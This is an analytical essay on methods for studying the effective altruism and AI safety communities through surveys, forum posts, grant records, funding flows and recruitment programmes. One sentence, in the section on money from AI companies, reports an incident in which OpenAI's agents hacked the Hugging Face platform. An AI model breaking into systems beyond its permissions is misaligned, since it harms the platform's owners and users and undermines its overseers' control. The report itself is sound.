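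Forum discussions can correct surveys in other ways, because members explain there how they understood the questions. Under the announcement of the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), several people objected to a question about how much LessWrong should charge. One asked what would happen to users who didn't want to pay $1,000. Another assumed the question was about putting up a paywall and said the right price was zero. If the average included such answers, it might be low because people dislike paywalls rather than because they have a low opinion of the site.

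Survey questions also change from year to year. Longtermist scores in the 2022 EA Survey were based on people's ratings of separate causes, while in 2024 respondents said directly how the movement's resources should be divided. Pedersen and Moss warn against treating the new figures as a replacement for the old ones. The 2025 LessWrong census dropped its questions about language models to save space, so it can't show whether more members now write with AI. Posts provide a continuous record across such changes and can show roughly when a debate began, but not how many people took a side.

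### Quoting leaders or counting members

Defenders of effective altruism often complain that critics quote a few striking lines and ignore the surveys. The member who replied to Malik made this complaint, saying that Malik had described effective altruists as a whole without citing any evidence of what they believed, although surveys had asked them how they reacted to the collapse of FTX. The member also objected to how Malik had changed a quotation. The philosopher Peter Singer had written that effective altruists "are sensitive to numbers", but Malik then criticised being "merely" sensitive to numbers, a view Singer hadn't expressed.

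Critics can reply, as Gleiberman does, that a small group of leaders and funders decides where the movement goes. Events in 2015 and 2016 support this view. A survey then would have found members focused on global poverty, just as the movement's main funder and its careers organisation were turning to AI. Members later moved towards AI too, and by 2024 it had drawn level with global health among their priorities. We would expect this if leaders shape members' opinions. But AI also became far more capable during those years, which could have persuaded members and leaders independently. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could check whether people who had little contact with the movement's organisations changed their minds as early as those who had a lot.

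Some members make the same distinction as the critics. One, replying to the disillusioned member, thought the major donors had changed their priorities but wasn't sure how many other people had. Another pointed out that the community had become more focused on AI, but that spending on global health and animals might not have fallen. Researchers need grant records, not quotations or surveys, to settle questions about spending.

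The dispute is easier to resolve once each side says whom it is talking about. A survey of 1,850 members is no defence against a criticism of one foundation, since most of those members have no say in its grants, and a remark by the head of that foundation does not show what a student in Manila thinks. A critic who quotes a leader should show that the leader could act on the remark, and preferably that the leader did so. Neither side's argument justifies quoting an obscure user's strangest post, because that user is neither typical nor powerful.

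### Checking a claim

Before publishing a claim about the movement, a researcher can ask exactly what it says, whom it is about, and whether a record other than the posts agrees with it. "Effective altruism is now mostly about AI" could mean at least four things:

| Claim | About whom | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| This author thinks AI matters most | One person | Donations and career moves |
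| AI is what the forum's regulars care about most | People who post and vote | How many different people vote for posts on each cause |
| Most effective altruists put AI first | The whole movement | The EA Survey, adjusted for engagement |
| The organisations now work mainly on AI | Organisations | Grants, budgets and job adverts |

The 2024 survey contradicts the claim about most effective altruists. Only 35% rated AI a top priority, and some of them rated other causes just as highly. The claim about organisations is probably true of 80,000 Hours since 2025 and false of GiveWell, so the claim should name the organisations it means. Andreu's count from eleven threads weakly supports the claim about the forum's regulars, but the number of voters would be better evidence.

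The record also has to be independent of the posts. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, note that people have "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stands, and invite EA Forum readers to vote on disputed questions. They plan to compare the results with the answers of a panel of 14 researchers. However, the readers who vote in a forum poll are likely to be much the same people who post there, so agreement between the poll and a count of posts would add little evidence of what the movement believes.

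When a record of what someone did conflicts with what they posted, the researcher has to find out why before accusing them of insincerity. Someone may write that AI is the most important problem and still donate only to malaria charities, perhaps because they think AI research needs skilled people more than it needs their money. If they have also left a job in banking to work on AI safety, the career move is better evidence of what they believe than the donations.

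## Tracing organisations and money

Forum posts and surveys can show that effective altruists talk about AI more than they used to, but not whether they have stopped funding malaria nets. Grant announcements, tax returns and other official records are better evidence of that. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, puts its global health grants for 2025 at $418 million in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Each organisation expects to reach about $1 billion in 2026. So effective altruists are spending far more on AI, but also more on global health.

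A researcher using figures like these needs to know what kind of record they come from and whether another funder has reported the same money.

### What each record proves

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves out | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's grant database | The funder reports awarding this sum to this recipient | Grants the funder chose not to publish | Weeks or months |
| US charity's tax return | Income, spending, top salaries, grants to American organisations | Most donors' names | Up to 22 months |
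| UK charity and company registers | Legal name, trustees or directors, yearly accounts | Most individual donations | Nine or ten months after the financial year for accounts, weeks for new directors |
| UK land title | Who owns a property and usually the price | Whose money paid for it, and why | Weeks or months |
| Staff page | The organisation listed this person | Pay, hours and exact dates | Until someone updates the page |
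| Archived website | What a page contained on one day | When and why it changed | The gap between saved copies |

The 22-month delay comes from American filing deadlines. A charity that uses the calendar year must file by mid-May but can get an extension to mid-November, so it may not disclose a grant from January 2025 until November 2026. Some donors never appear, because they give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they recommend grants. That charity's tax return names the recipient but not the donor.

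Gleiberman followed money between effective altruist organisations using tax forms, audited accounts and grant databases. The Centre for Effective Altruism wouldn't confirm that it had bought Wytham Abbey, so she relied on the title deeds, which anyone can buy copies of for a few pounds without the owner's consent. The deeds showed who owned the Abbey, but not who had paid for it. Members learned in December 2022 that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had made a grant for it. Recording the £15 million as money spent on conferences would be a mistake, because the charity still had a building it could sell. It put the Abbey on the market in 2024.

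Names can also mislead. Until 2022, "Centre for Effective Altruism" was the legal name of a charity that housed several projects, including 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. The charity then renamed itself the Effective Ventures Foundation. The project that runs the EA Forum and the movement's conferences kept the old name and later separated from the charity. Anyone who treats the charity's 2020 accounts as the budget of today's Centre will overstate that budget. It is safer to search by the charity's registration number, which stayed the same.

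### Mapping transhumanism from guest lists

Researchers can also use records to trace connections between people that don't involve money. Dreher (2023), in *Organisation und Ideologie des Transhumanismus*, reconstructed the history of organised transhumanism from websites, publications, and lists of conference speakers and dinner guests. He treats it as a "pioneer community", the sociologist Andreas Hepp's term for a group that promotes a new technology and sees itself as ahead of its time. Such communities form, peak and fade. To judge how far along this course transhumanism was, Dreher looked at how many organisations, events and regular publications it had.

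He distinguishes four phases. From 1957 to 1986, transhumanism consisted mostly of books and loose discussion circles. Between 1987 and 2000, enthusiasts founded the Extropy Institute, the World Transhumanist Association and similar bodies. Academic institutes followed from 2000 to 2012, including Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Since about 2005, companies have entered the field, especially ones that hope to slow or reverse ageing.

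The guest lists show who had a chance to meet. Max More spoke at all five of the Extropy Institute's conferences between 1994 and 2001, and Bostrom spoke in 1999. The Edge Foundation, a network of science writers and researchers, held dinners that brought such thinkers together with the heads of technology companies. Bostrom and Google's Larry Page are on its guest lists for both 2009 and 2015. Dreher is sensible not to guess what came of the dinners, because a guest list can't show whether two people spoke.

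Dreher found hardly any links between the anti-ageing companies and the older transhumanist organisations, but his own account contains at least one. The investor Peter Thiel helped Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil to start the Singularity Summit, a conference on AI, in 2006. Thiel later backed Unity Biotechnology, one of the seven anti-ageing companies in Dreher's table. Researchers might find more such links in investor records, since websites and speaker lists can easily omit them.

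Dreher also sees signs of decline. Several conference series had ended, and in January 2023 the latest news item on Humanity+'s website was eleven months old. He concludes cautiously that the community may be starting to fade. However, its members may have moved to organisations with other names, as Bostrom did when he turned to existential risk. A researcher could check this by looking for the speakers from the 1990s on later staff pages.

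Dreher's study also shows how much a financial total can depend on what is counted. He cites two market researchers' estimates of the global market for human enhancement, $216 million and $64.8 billion. The second is 300 times the first, largely because some analysts count products such as smartwatches.

### Who pays for what in 2026

Coefficient Giving, which took its present name in November 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025. More than $200 million of that came from other donors, which leaves roughly four fifths from Moskovitz and Tuna.

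The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the EA Forum, describes the smaller funders. Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made 89 grants in 2025. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. Regranting funds collect money from donors and let other people choose the recipients. They include Manifund, which gives individuals their own budgets and publishes everything, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants of $5,000 to $200,000.

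Lightcone Infrastructure, which owns LessWrong, became a grantmaker in 2026 when Habryka announced Lightcone Commons. The initial funding for Lightcone Commons came from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, and it expected to give about $20 million that year. Some people who post about AI on LessWrong are therefore writing on a site whose owner might fund them.

| Funder | Cause | 2025 | 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
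|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety | $351m | Over $1bn | Funder's forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | AI safety | Over $60m | About $350m | Bulletin's estimate from the first half |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly AI risk | $35m | $20m–$40m | Funder's plan |
| Manifund | AI safety | $6m | $6m | Bulletin's estimate from the first half |
| GiveWell | Global health | $418m | About $1bn | Funder's forecast |

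The AI safety funding listed in the bulletin, including some from outside effective altruism, adds up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. No similar list exists for global health. GiveWell's total is a useful minimum, but Coefficient funds other health work, and many of GiveWell's donors may not consider themselves effective altruists.

Even for one funder and one year, the figures vary with the definition. Coefficient's technical AI safety team gave $157 million in 2025. Adding security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training new researchers, raises the total to $351 million. The bulletin's figure is $400 million because its compiler added up the public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. Comparing the $157 million with the 2026 forecast would show a more than sixfold increase, when the increase on Coefficient's own wider definition is about threefold.

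Commitments are also different from grants already made. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year to $1 billion. Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that by 30 November Coefficient had funded 30 such grants, worth about $373 million. It may still award the rest, but recording the whole $1 billion as grants already made would have overstated the total by more than $600 million. Similarly, Coefficient launched a "$165 million" fund for countries losing health aid, which will recommend at least $130 million in grants over three years (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

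Large grants often cover several years. Coefficient's $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, covers three years, or about $23 million a year. If funders count the full sum in the year they award it, their totals for 2026 will be higher than what their grantees spend that year, and their totals for 2027 may be lower.

Every total needs the date it was reported as well as the year it covers, because forecasts go out of date quickly. In March 2026 Coefficient's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. GiveWell reported that Coefficient at first committed only $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and expected them to make up a little over a tenth of its giving that year.

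These records also show that Coefficient's largest grant of any kind, made in August 2026, was for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which might surprise a reader of the EA Forum. Its largest AI safety grant was $160 million, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

### Counting the same money twice

Suppose a funder gives $10 million to a regranting fund, which passes $8 million on to research groups and keeps the rest for running costs and later grants. If both organisations report their grants accurately, the reported grants add up to $18 million, because the $8 million is counted twice. Only $10 million is new money, of which $8 million has reached the researchers.

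The right total depends on the question. To measure how much donors gave, a researcher should count money only when it first enters the network, for a total of $10 million. To measure how much research groups received, the researcher should leave out grants to other funders, for a total of $8 million. If the regranting fund had also received $5 million from another donor, donors would have given $15 million, but the research groups would still have received $8 million.

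The bulletin's compiler warns that some money appears in more than one row, but doesn't think this changes the overall picture much. That seems right for the small regranting funds, since Manifund, Lightcone Commons, the Long-Term Future Fund and the training organisation BlueDot Impact together account for less than 2% of the 2026 total. Double counting could matter more for Longview, because a donor who follows its advice may also report the grant.

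The problem can be much bigger in global health. Coefficient Giving notes that GiveWell co-funded the $276 million bed-net grant, so two funders could each list the full sum. Until now, Coefficient has usually paid charities directly on GiveWell's recommendation. Under the plan Reid describes, it will instead give GiveWell $2 billion for malaria in 2027 and 2028. GiveWell will then make the grants, some through the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, so three organisations could include the same money in their totals.

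As a precaution, researchers can give each grant its own row, with the payer, recipient, amount, award date and years covered, and mark every recipient that also makes grants. They can then calculate either total without going back to the documents.

### The rise and fall of the FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead ran it and William MacAskill advised it. The fund hoped to give at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. People who had never raised money before now had budgets, and some left their jobs as a result.

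On 10 November the fund's team resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Some organisations also had to give back money. Effective Ventures, for example, agreed to return about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

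A researcher who copied the fund's grant list that October would have had an accurate record of its awards but a poor guide to how much money recipients eventually received. To find that out, the researcher would need bank statements or the recipients' later accounts.

The collapse also tested the idea that two large donors are much safer than one. Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply to it, which helped some of them. But Moskovitz's fortune came largely from Facebook's parent company, Meta, whose shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022, so the movement's two biggest sources of money shrank in the same year.

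The AI safety field survived and recovered. In 2024 Coefficient committed $168 million to it, more than everything the Future Fund had reported by June 2022. But by 2025 Coefficient accounted for almost three quarters of the money in the bulletin, so the field still depended heavily on one couple. Researchers can measure this dependence by calculating each organisation's income without its largest donor and how many months its reserves would then last.

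### Money from the AI companies

Coefficient's share of the bulletin's total is likely to fall to about 56% in 2026, as other funders grow. But some of the new money comes from the AI industry. The bulletin forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million in 2026, up from nothing in 2025. Anthropic's founders and employees could eventually give far more.

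Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In October 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price, which valued their shares at about $99 billion. Four weeks later, after the company had listed on the stock market, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put the pledge at $112 billion. The pledge's value had risen by more than $30 billion without any donations being made. The company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, so it shows that the founders made a promise, but not that any charity has a right to the money.

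The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make those shares worth $75 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their own shares until spring 2027, and nobody yet knows which causes they will choose. Some employees have ties to effective altruism, but it would be wrong to count all this wealth as the movement's money.

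Reid explains that Coefficient is spending faster on global health partly because it expects other donors to arrive. Once they do, the cheapest ways of saving lives will already have funding, so a dollar should do more good now than later. Coefficient also wants to give charities time to hire staff before larger sums reach them. If the AI companies' shares fell sharply, those charities might have expanded to receive donations that never arrived.

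Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a more awkward dependence. Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, helped to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, yet the next wave of money for such work depends on AI companies' success on the stock market. This doesn't show that a grantee has softened its criticism. A researcher could check by comparing what safety groups publish about companies whose shareholders fund them with what they publish about other companies.

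Charities for the world's poor may come to share this dependence. The Against Malaria Foundation, a bed-net charity, announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that Coefficient had promised it shares from those investments. A map that separates malaria work from AI would miss this connection.

### How effective altruists measure "effectiveness"

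Grant records show what funders chose, but not how they decided that one choice was better than another. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) studied how funders made these judgements about tropical diseases, cultured meat (grown from animal cells without slaughter) and AI safety. They combined three earlier studies, which included 177 interviews in total, with 40 more interviews and an analysis of documents from each field.

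Some researchers have found what they call "philanthropic metric work", the creation of categories, estimates and rankings that make different causes comparable. Effective altruists often rank causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness: how big a problem is, how easily people can make progress on it, and how little attention it gets. Somebody has to decide what counts towards each of these before anyone can measure it.

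Public-health specialists used the term "neglected tropical diseases" for illnesses that received less attention than HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In 2015 Max Dalton, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, included those three as well, because they lacked money relative to the harm they did. His definition may suit a donor better, since an extra dollar can do a lot of good even against a famous disease, but it changes which charities appear in the ranking.

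Estimates become less certain as causes become more speculative. Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities, rated one cultured-meat charity favourably even though it considered its own estimate for the charity too speculative to rely on. It suggested that affordable cultured meat might be 10 to 70 years away. AI safety funders relied on their own judgement and conversations with experts. One interviewee called the large expected values in longtermist arguments "magic numbers".

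Taillandier and her colleagues conclude that effective altruists' metrics leave plenty of room for personal intuitions and values, and their interviews support this well. They go further and write that effective altruists insist self-appointed experts are more likely than academics to make morally valuable choices. But several of their interviewees doubted that such experts choose better, and one said that people had "rightly criticized" the movement for its lack of professional experience.

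The study's own evidence also shows that facts can constrain the metrics. Giving What We Can revised its estimate for deworming in 2012 after errors were found in the underlying figures, and GiveWell stopped recommending a prominent deworming charity in 2022. Such reversals would be hard to explain if the metrics only reflected what people already wanted to fund.

GiveWell used to fund programmes that it estimated to be at least eight times as cost-effective as a fixed benchmark. In 2026 it lowered the threshold to six times because it had more money to spend, not because the programmes had improved. It expected the change to allow around $90 million in extra grants. As GiveWell explains, whether a programme qualifies for funding therefore depends partly on the size of the budget. The estimate for each programme still depends on evidence about nets, vaccines and deaths.

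### Does money change what people believe?

If a community's beliefs and its funding change together, the money may have influenced the beliefs, donors may have funded people who already agreed with them, or members may have persuaded the donors. The order of events can help distinguish these explanations.

In the early years, concern about AI risk mostly came before the funding for it. Gleiberman cites 18 posts and articles from 2010 to 2014 about AI and other existential risks, published before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority. In 2011, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, explained why he wouldn't recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute, although he shared many of its views. According to Taillandier and her colleagues, Open Philanthropy changed its position in 2015. Karnofsky credited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and an open letter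 on AI, so in this case the writers seem to have influenced the funder.

The later dates give more support to the idea that money influences belief, since most members moved towards AI only after the main funder had. However, rapid progress in AI could have persuaded both the funder and the members.

Money can also change a community without changing anyone's mind. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a small student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and recent ones have had around 100. If most of them already worried about AI, the grants made such people more numerous and more prominent in the movement. A survey would then show the movement's average opinion shifting, even if no member had changed their mind.

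Funding from outside the movement may discourage work on AI risk. A computer science professor told Taillandier and her colleagues that he would lose his funding if he worked on AI safety, and could then support fewer students. If a researcher counts only effective altruist grants, money will seem to explain his former student's interest in AI risk but not the professor's silence about it.

Researchers need dates for individual people to separate these effects. A blogger might write about malaria until March, get an AI safety grant in June and start writing about AI in July. Those dates alone would suggest that the grant changed the blogger's interests. If the blogger applied in February, though, the change of mind probably came first, or the blogger had already started adapting to what funders wanted. Posts about AI from years before the application would be much better evidence of an independent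 belief. Job adverts can serve the same purpose for organisations. A group that advertised for AI researchers six months before its first AI grant either had its own reasons or knew that the money was coming, and its board minutes might show which.

Comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out would be even more informative. Because Manifund is so open, a researcher could find proposals of similar quality, only some of which raised enough money, and follow what the applicants wrote over the next two years. If the funded applicants moved towards their donors' views and the others didn't, that would suggest that money changes beliefs.

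The FTX collapse offers another test, because hundreds of people lost a funder for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If their beliefs had depended on the money, some should have drifted away from the Future Fund's priorities once it was gone. But OpenAI released ChatGPT only 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy, which gave people a new reason to think about AI. A researcher would therefore need to compare the former grantees with people who did similar work in 2022 but had a different funder.

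## Tracing how people are recruited and trained

AI safety work requires people who want to do it and know how, as well as grants to pay them. Most people who take these jobs first spend months or years reading, joining groups and taking courses. These steps leave records, such as syllabuses, application figures and staff pages, which researchers can use to study how people enter the field, including those who have never written about doing so.

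### From a first book to a job

Shazeda Ahmed studied the AI safety community with four colleagues at Princeton. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a 2024 podcast episode, she said that many of the people they looked at had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics or philosophy. They began by reading a few blogs and then the same small set of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's books, and some also read fiction. According to Transformer, many prominent researchers say that Yudkowsky's writing, including his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, shaped their decision to join the field.

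At university, readers can join one of the hundreds of local groups that the Centre for Effective Altruism coordinates and funds. Gleiberman found that one of the Centre's projects also wrote the syllabuses for the groups' introductory courses. Members who want to change career can get coaching from 80,000 Hours and use its job board, which is sorted by cause. Ahmed noticed that the board listed AI jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. The Centre also runs the EA Global conferences and chooses who attends.

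Recruits next do their first piece of research. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to academic mathematicians, recommends MATS and SPAR, two programmes that match newcomers with mentors. People then find work at AI companies, nonprofits, universities or policy bodies. On Hendrix's podcast, the researcher Jacob Metcalf said effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress.

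Some people move along this route very quickly. Gleiberman describes a 17-year-old who, within about a year of getting involved, had work experience at Bostrom's institute, an internship, a place at a summer programme, a university scholarship and a $50,000 fellowship. The teenager also had a grant to leave school early and study for A-levels in the Oxford building that housed the Centre. The case shows what the programmes allowed, but Gleiberman chose it because it was striking, and it dates from 2022, when money was unusually plentiful, so it doesn't show what usually happened.

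Others never take this route. John Sherman had worked in television and video production for decades when he read a 2023 magazine article by Yudkowsky. He now runs a nonprofit that explains the danger of extinction to the public. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he says he knew nothing about AI until a couple of years ago. The Transformer article also describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

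The usual route into the field suits researchers best. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that effective altruists and rationalists admire original research more than building organisations, and that 80,000 Hours features researchers and academics more than founders. If so, when a study finds the field full of researchers, that finding partly reflects the preferences of the people who run the programmes and podcasts.

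### How many people get through

Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Harvard admits about one applicant in 25. MATS has recently taken around 100 fellows at a time, so each cohort probably attracts roughly 2,000 applications.

These figures are a better measure of interest in the field than of its growth, because people can apply to several programmes and reapply the next year. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a digest of other people's studies, puts the field at about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025, of which 600 were technical. It gives yearly growth rates of 21% for technical jobs and 30% for the rest. At those rates the field would add only about 280 jobs in 2026, far fewer than the number of applicants to a single MATS cohort. The real number may be higher, since funding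 for AI safety has roughly tripled this year, but most applicants will still have to do something else.

The digest also reports that 37% of the people on a 2022 BlueDot Impact course went on to work in the field full-time. Some of them would have done so anyway, so the course didn't cause all those careers. Suppose that 25% of applicants who narrowly missed a place also ended up in full-time safety jobs. The course would then account for only 12 of the 37 percentage points. If it had cost $10,000 for each graduate now in the field, it would have cost about $31,000 for each person who wouldn't have joined without it.

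### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would put its new effort into helping people work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it explains that companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, and that people can still influence it before governments and companies settle on laws and norms.

The organisation kept its older articles online but said it might promote them less. It planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and to list jobs in other fields only if they met a higher standard. It admitted that those fields would get less attention, and pointed readers to other advisers, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

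The shift to AI changed some parts of 80,000 Hours more than others. AI already topped its list of problems, and its advisers already prioritised people interested in AI. Its podcast had covered many subjects, so listeners were more likely to notice a difference. In *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a new member thought the decision might be justified but was wary because the organisation had asked for so little input. Even so, newcomers now learn at once what 80,000 Hours cares about most. In 2011, Utilitymonster advised almost the opposite, leading with saving lives.

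The change makes some comparisons over time unreliable. If AI jobs make up a larger share of the board in 2026 than in 2024, part of the increase will come from the stricter rule for other jobs. People who want to work on malaria may also stop visiting the site. New effective altruists would then be more interested in AI than earlier ones, even if nobody had persuaded them of anything after they joined.

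### The funnel model

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, May 2018* (2018) introduced several models of how the movement works. The best known is its *The funnel model*, which is borrowed from sales, where many people are interested in a product, fewer read about a particular version of it, and fewer still buy it and come back for more. The Centre added that it wasn't selling anything. It wanted people at every stage to understand effective altruism accurately, because members of a community talk to one another.

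The stages come from Centre for Effective Altruism's *The Concentric Circles model*:

| Step | What people do once they have taken it | Main programmes in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience to follower | Understand the basic principles | Newsletter, local groups |
| Follower to participant | Use the movement's research when they donate | Local groups, Giving What We Can, regional conferences |
| Participant to contributor | Help the movement grow, for example by running a group | EA Global, internships |
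| Contributor to core | Devote most of their resources, and their career, to doing good | Grants, coaching, small events |
| Core to leadership | Lead an organisation or develop the movement's ideas | Leaders' Forum |

In 2018 the Centre concentrated on helping contributors join the core. Its description of the funnel doesn't discuss people who leave, but a 2019 guide for local groups, quoted by Gleiberman, calls their departure "leakage" and says it can happen at any stage. The guide tells organisers always to avoid it, but also says that getting a few people all the way through the funnel matters more than moving everyone one step. "Leakage" is an unfortunate word because it makes no distinction between someone who understood the arguments and rejected them and someone who moved house and lost touch.

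The Centre for Effective Altruism's priorities have changed more than once. Early on, members used popular books and talks to reach as many people as possible. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan, who worked there, argued that mass media garbled the ideas and that explaining them to fewer people in person was better. By 2021 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours was warning that the supply of moderately engaged people would run out unless more newcomers arrived. After moderate declines in 2023 and 2024, the Centre reported growth of 20-25% in every tier of its funnel in the first year of its 2025-26 strategy, compared with targets of 7.5-10%. These figures don't show how many people moved from one tier to the next.

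Members have criticised the model too. Agarwalla and Khandelwal object that it defines people by what they contribute to the movement's goals. By that standard, a civil servant who read one book and then improved a national vaccination programme would still be near the top of the funnel. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* warns that if everyone recruits other people, nobody will be left to do the work. The Centre for Effective Altruism itself says in *Models of Community Building* that each of its models hides important issues.

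Gleiberman reads the funnel as a path from poverty at the top to AI at the bottom, but the Centre's description of the funnel doesn't mention any causes. She also describes core members as people who contribute through their careers rather than by donating, whereas the Centre's definition includes people who earn to give. A banker who gives most of her salary to malaria charities and keeps up with the movement's ideas could belong to the core under this definition. The Centre's diagrams don't show whether such people had as much influence in practice as those who worked on AI.

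### Persuaded or indoctrinated?

Gleiberman describes the journey from malaria to AI as indoctrination and notes that effective altruists themselves talk about "converting" people. One effective altruist wrote in 2020 that younger people might be easier to convert because they have lower standards for judging whether someone is knowledgeable. Gleiberman also thinks that when members urge newcomers to take unusual ideas seriously, they mean one particular set of ideas.

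Several members she quotes describe something more like ordinary persuasion. One had cared mostly about global poverty but, after getting involved in the community, saw animal welfare and existential risk as overwhelmingly important by 2013. Another wrote in 2022 that they and many others had joined for causes that help people or animals now, then learned about longtermism and eventually widened their focus.

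A third account, from 2020, is harder to classify. The writer thought longtermism seemed well argued, but also felt "a vague obligation to join in" because nearly all the smart effective altruists they trusted believed in it. It is often sensible to trust people who know more than we do, which is how most of us accept climate science. It becomes a problem when those people are also trusting one another, because only two or three of a hundred believers may have checked the argument.

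These accounts can't settle the dispute. People who had been indoctrinated would probably also say that good arguments had convinced them. And most of the accounts come from people who stayed, so they leave out newcomers who heard the same arguments, found them weak and left.

It would be more useful to find out what people understand when they finish a course. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, drafted in 2022, warns that members of reading groups may skim the texts and accept conclusions without understanding the arguments for them. Others may notice their confusion and accept the conclusions anyway. Gleiberman fears something similar, but the post treats it as a failure, since people who believe bad arguments are unlikely to do useful research. To see how common this is, someone could ask both people finishing a reading course and students finishing a course in development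 economics to state the best objection to what they had learned.

### How opinion can shift when nobody changes their mind

Long-standing effective altruists tend to care more about AI than newcomers do. This may be because the movement changes people's minds, whether by argument or by pressure, or because people who care about poverty are more likely to leave.

Suppose that 100 people join, and that 70 of them put poverty first and 30 put AI first. Two years later, 14 of the first group and 18 of the second are still members:

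| | Poverty first | AI first | Share putting AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Left | 56 | 12 | 18% |
| Stayed | 14 | 18 | 56% |

Support for AI has risen from 30% to 56%, although nobody has changed their mind. The figure would also be 56% if all 100 had stayed and persuasion had moved 26 of them from poverty to AI. A researcher who surveys only current members can't tell whether the rise came from persuasion or from changes in membership.

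The report on the 2017 EA Survey concluded that AI seems more appealing "with time and further exposure". If it reached this conclusion by comparing newcomers with veterans, the difference could also be explained by people less concerned about AI leaving, or by changes in who was joining. A much larger share of early members than of later ones had come through LessWrong, so many veterans may already have been worried about AI when they joined.

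Gleiberman herself writes that many people who resisted the focus on AI seem to have drifted away since 2018 while still believing in effective giving. This is some evidence of selective departure, and it weakens the case for indoctrination, because those people heard the arguments for focusing on AI and weren't converted. But departures probably don't explain everything. Many respondents to the 2019 EA Survey said they had changed their main cause since joining. They were relying on memory, and people who had left were unlikely to answer, but it would be surprising if so many had imagined the change.

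To separate the explanations, researchers need to question the same people when they join and again a few years later, including those who have left. In the example, the original 100 would still be divided 70 to 30 if departures explained the whole change, and 44 to 56 if persuasion did. Real data would probably fall between the two.

Some existing data track the same people over time. The BlueDot figure follows students into their later jobs, but doesn't show what they believed before or after the course. Many people have answered the LessWrong survey more than once, so linking their answers could show who changed their mind, but not what happened to those who stopped answering. Programmes such as MATS could help by asking all applicants, whether or not they get a place, for permission to contact them again in three years. Applicants may exaggerate their interest in AI to please the selectors,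 so the selectors should not be able to identify who gave which answers in the first questionnaire.

Even good data of this kind wouldn't show why someone changed their mind. To find out, researchers would need to ask what people had read, whom they had talked to, and whether a job had depended on their view.

### How Ahmed and colleagues explain the community

Ahmed and her colleagues began their study in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund was giving large sums to AI safety. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had often met people interested in AI safety at academic and industry events and noticed that they formed a close group outside the mainstream. For their 2024 paper on how this group sustains itself, the team started with the people and projects the fund supported, and analysed four places where members produce ideas and pass them on.

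The team studied forums and career advice. Newcomers find people to argue with on forums, and job boards help them find ways to act on their new interest. The team also studied forecasting, in which members put dates and probabilities on future AI. A forecast can make a distant danger feel urgent enough to change careers for. 80,000 Hours later cited the prospect of AGI by 2030 as a reason for changing its own direction.

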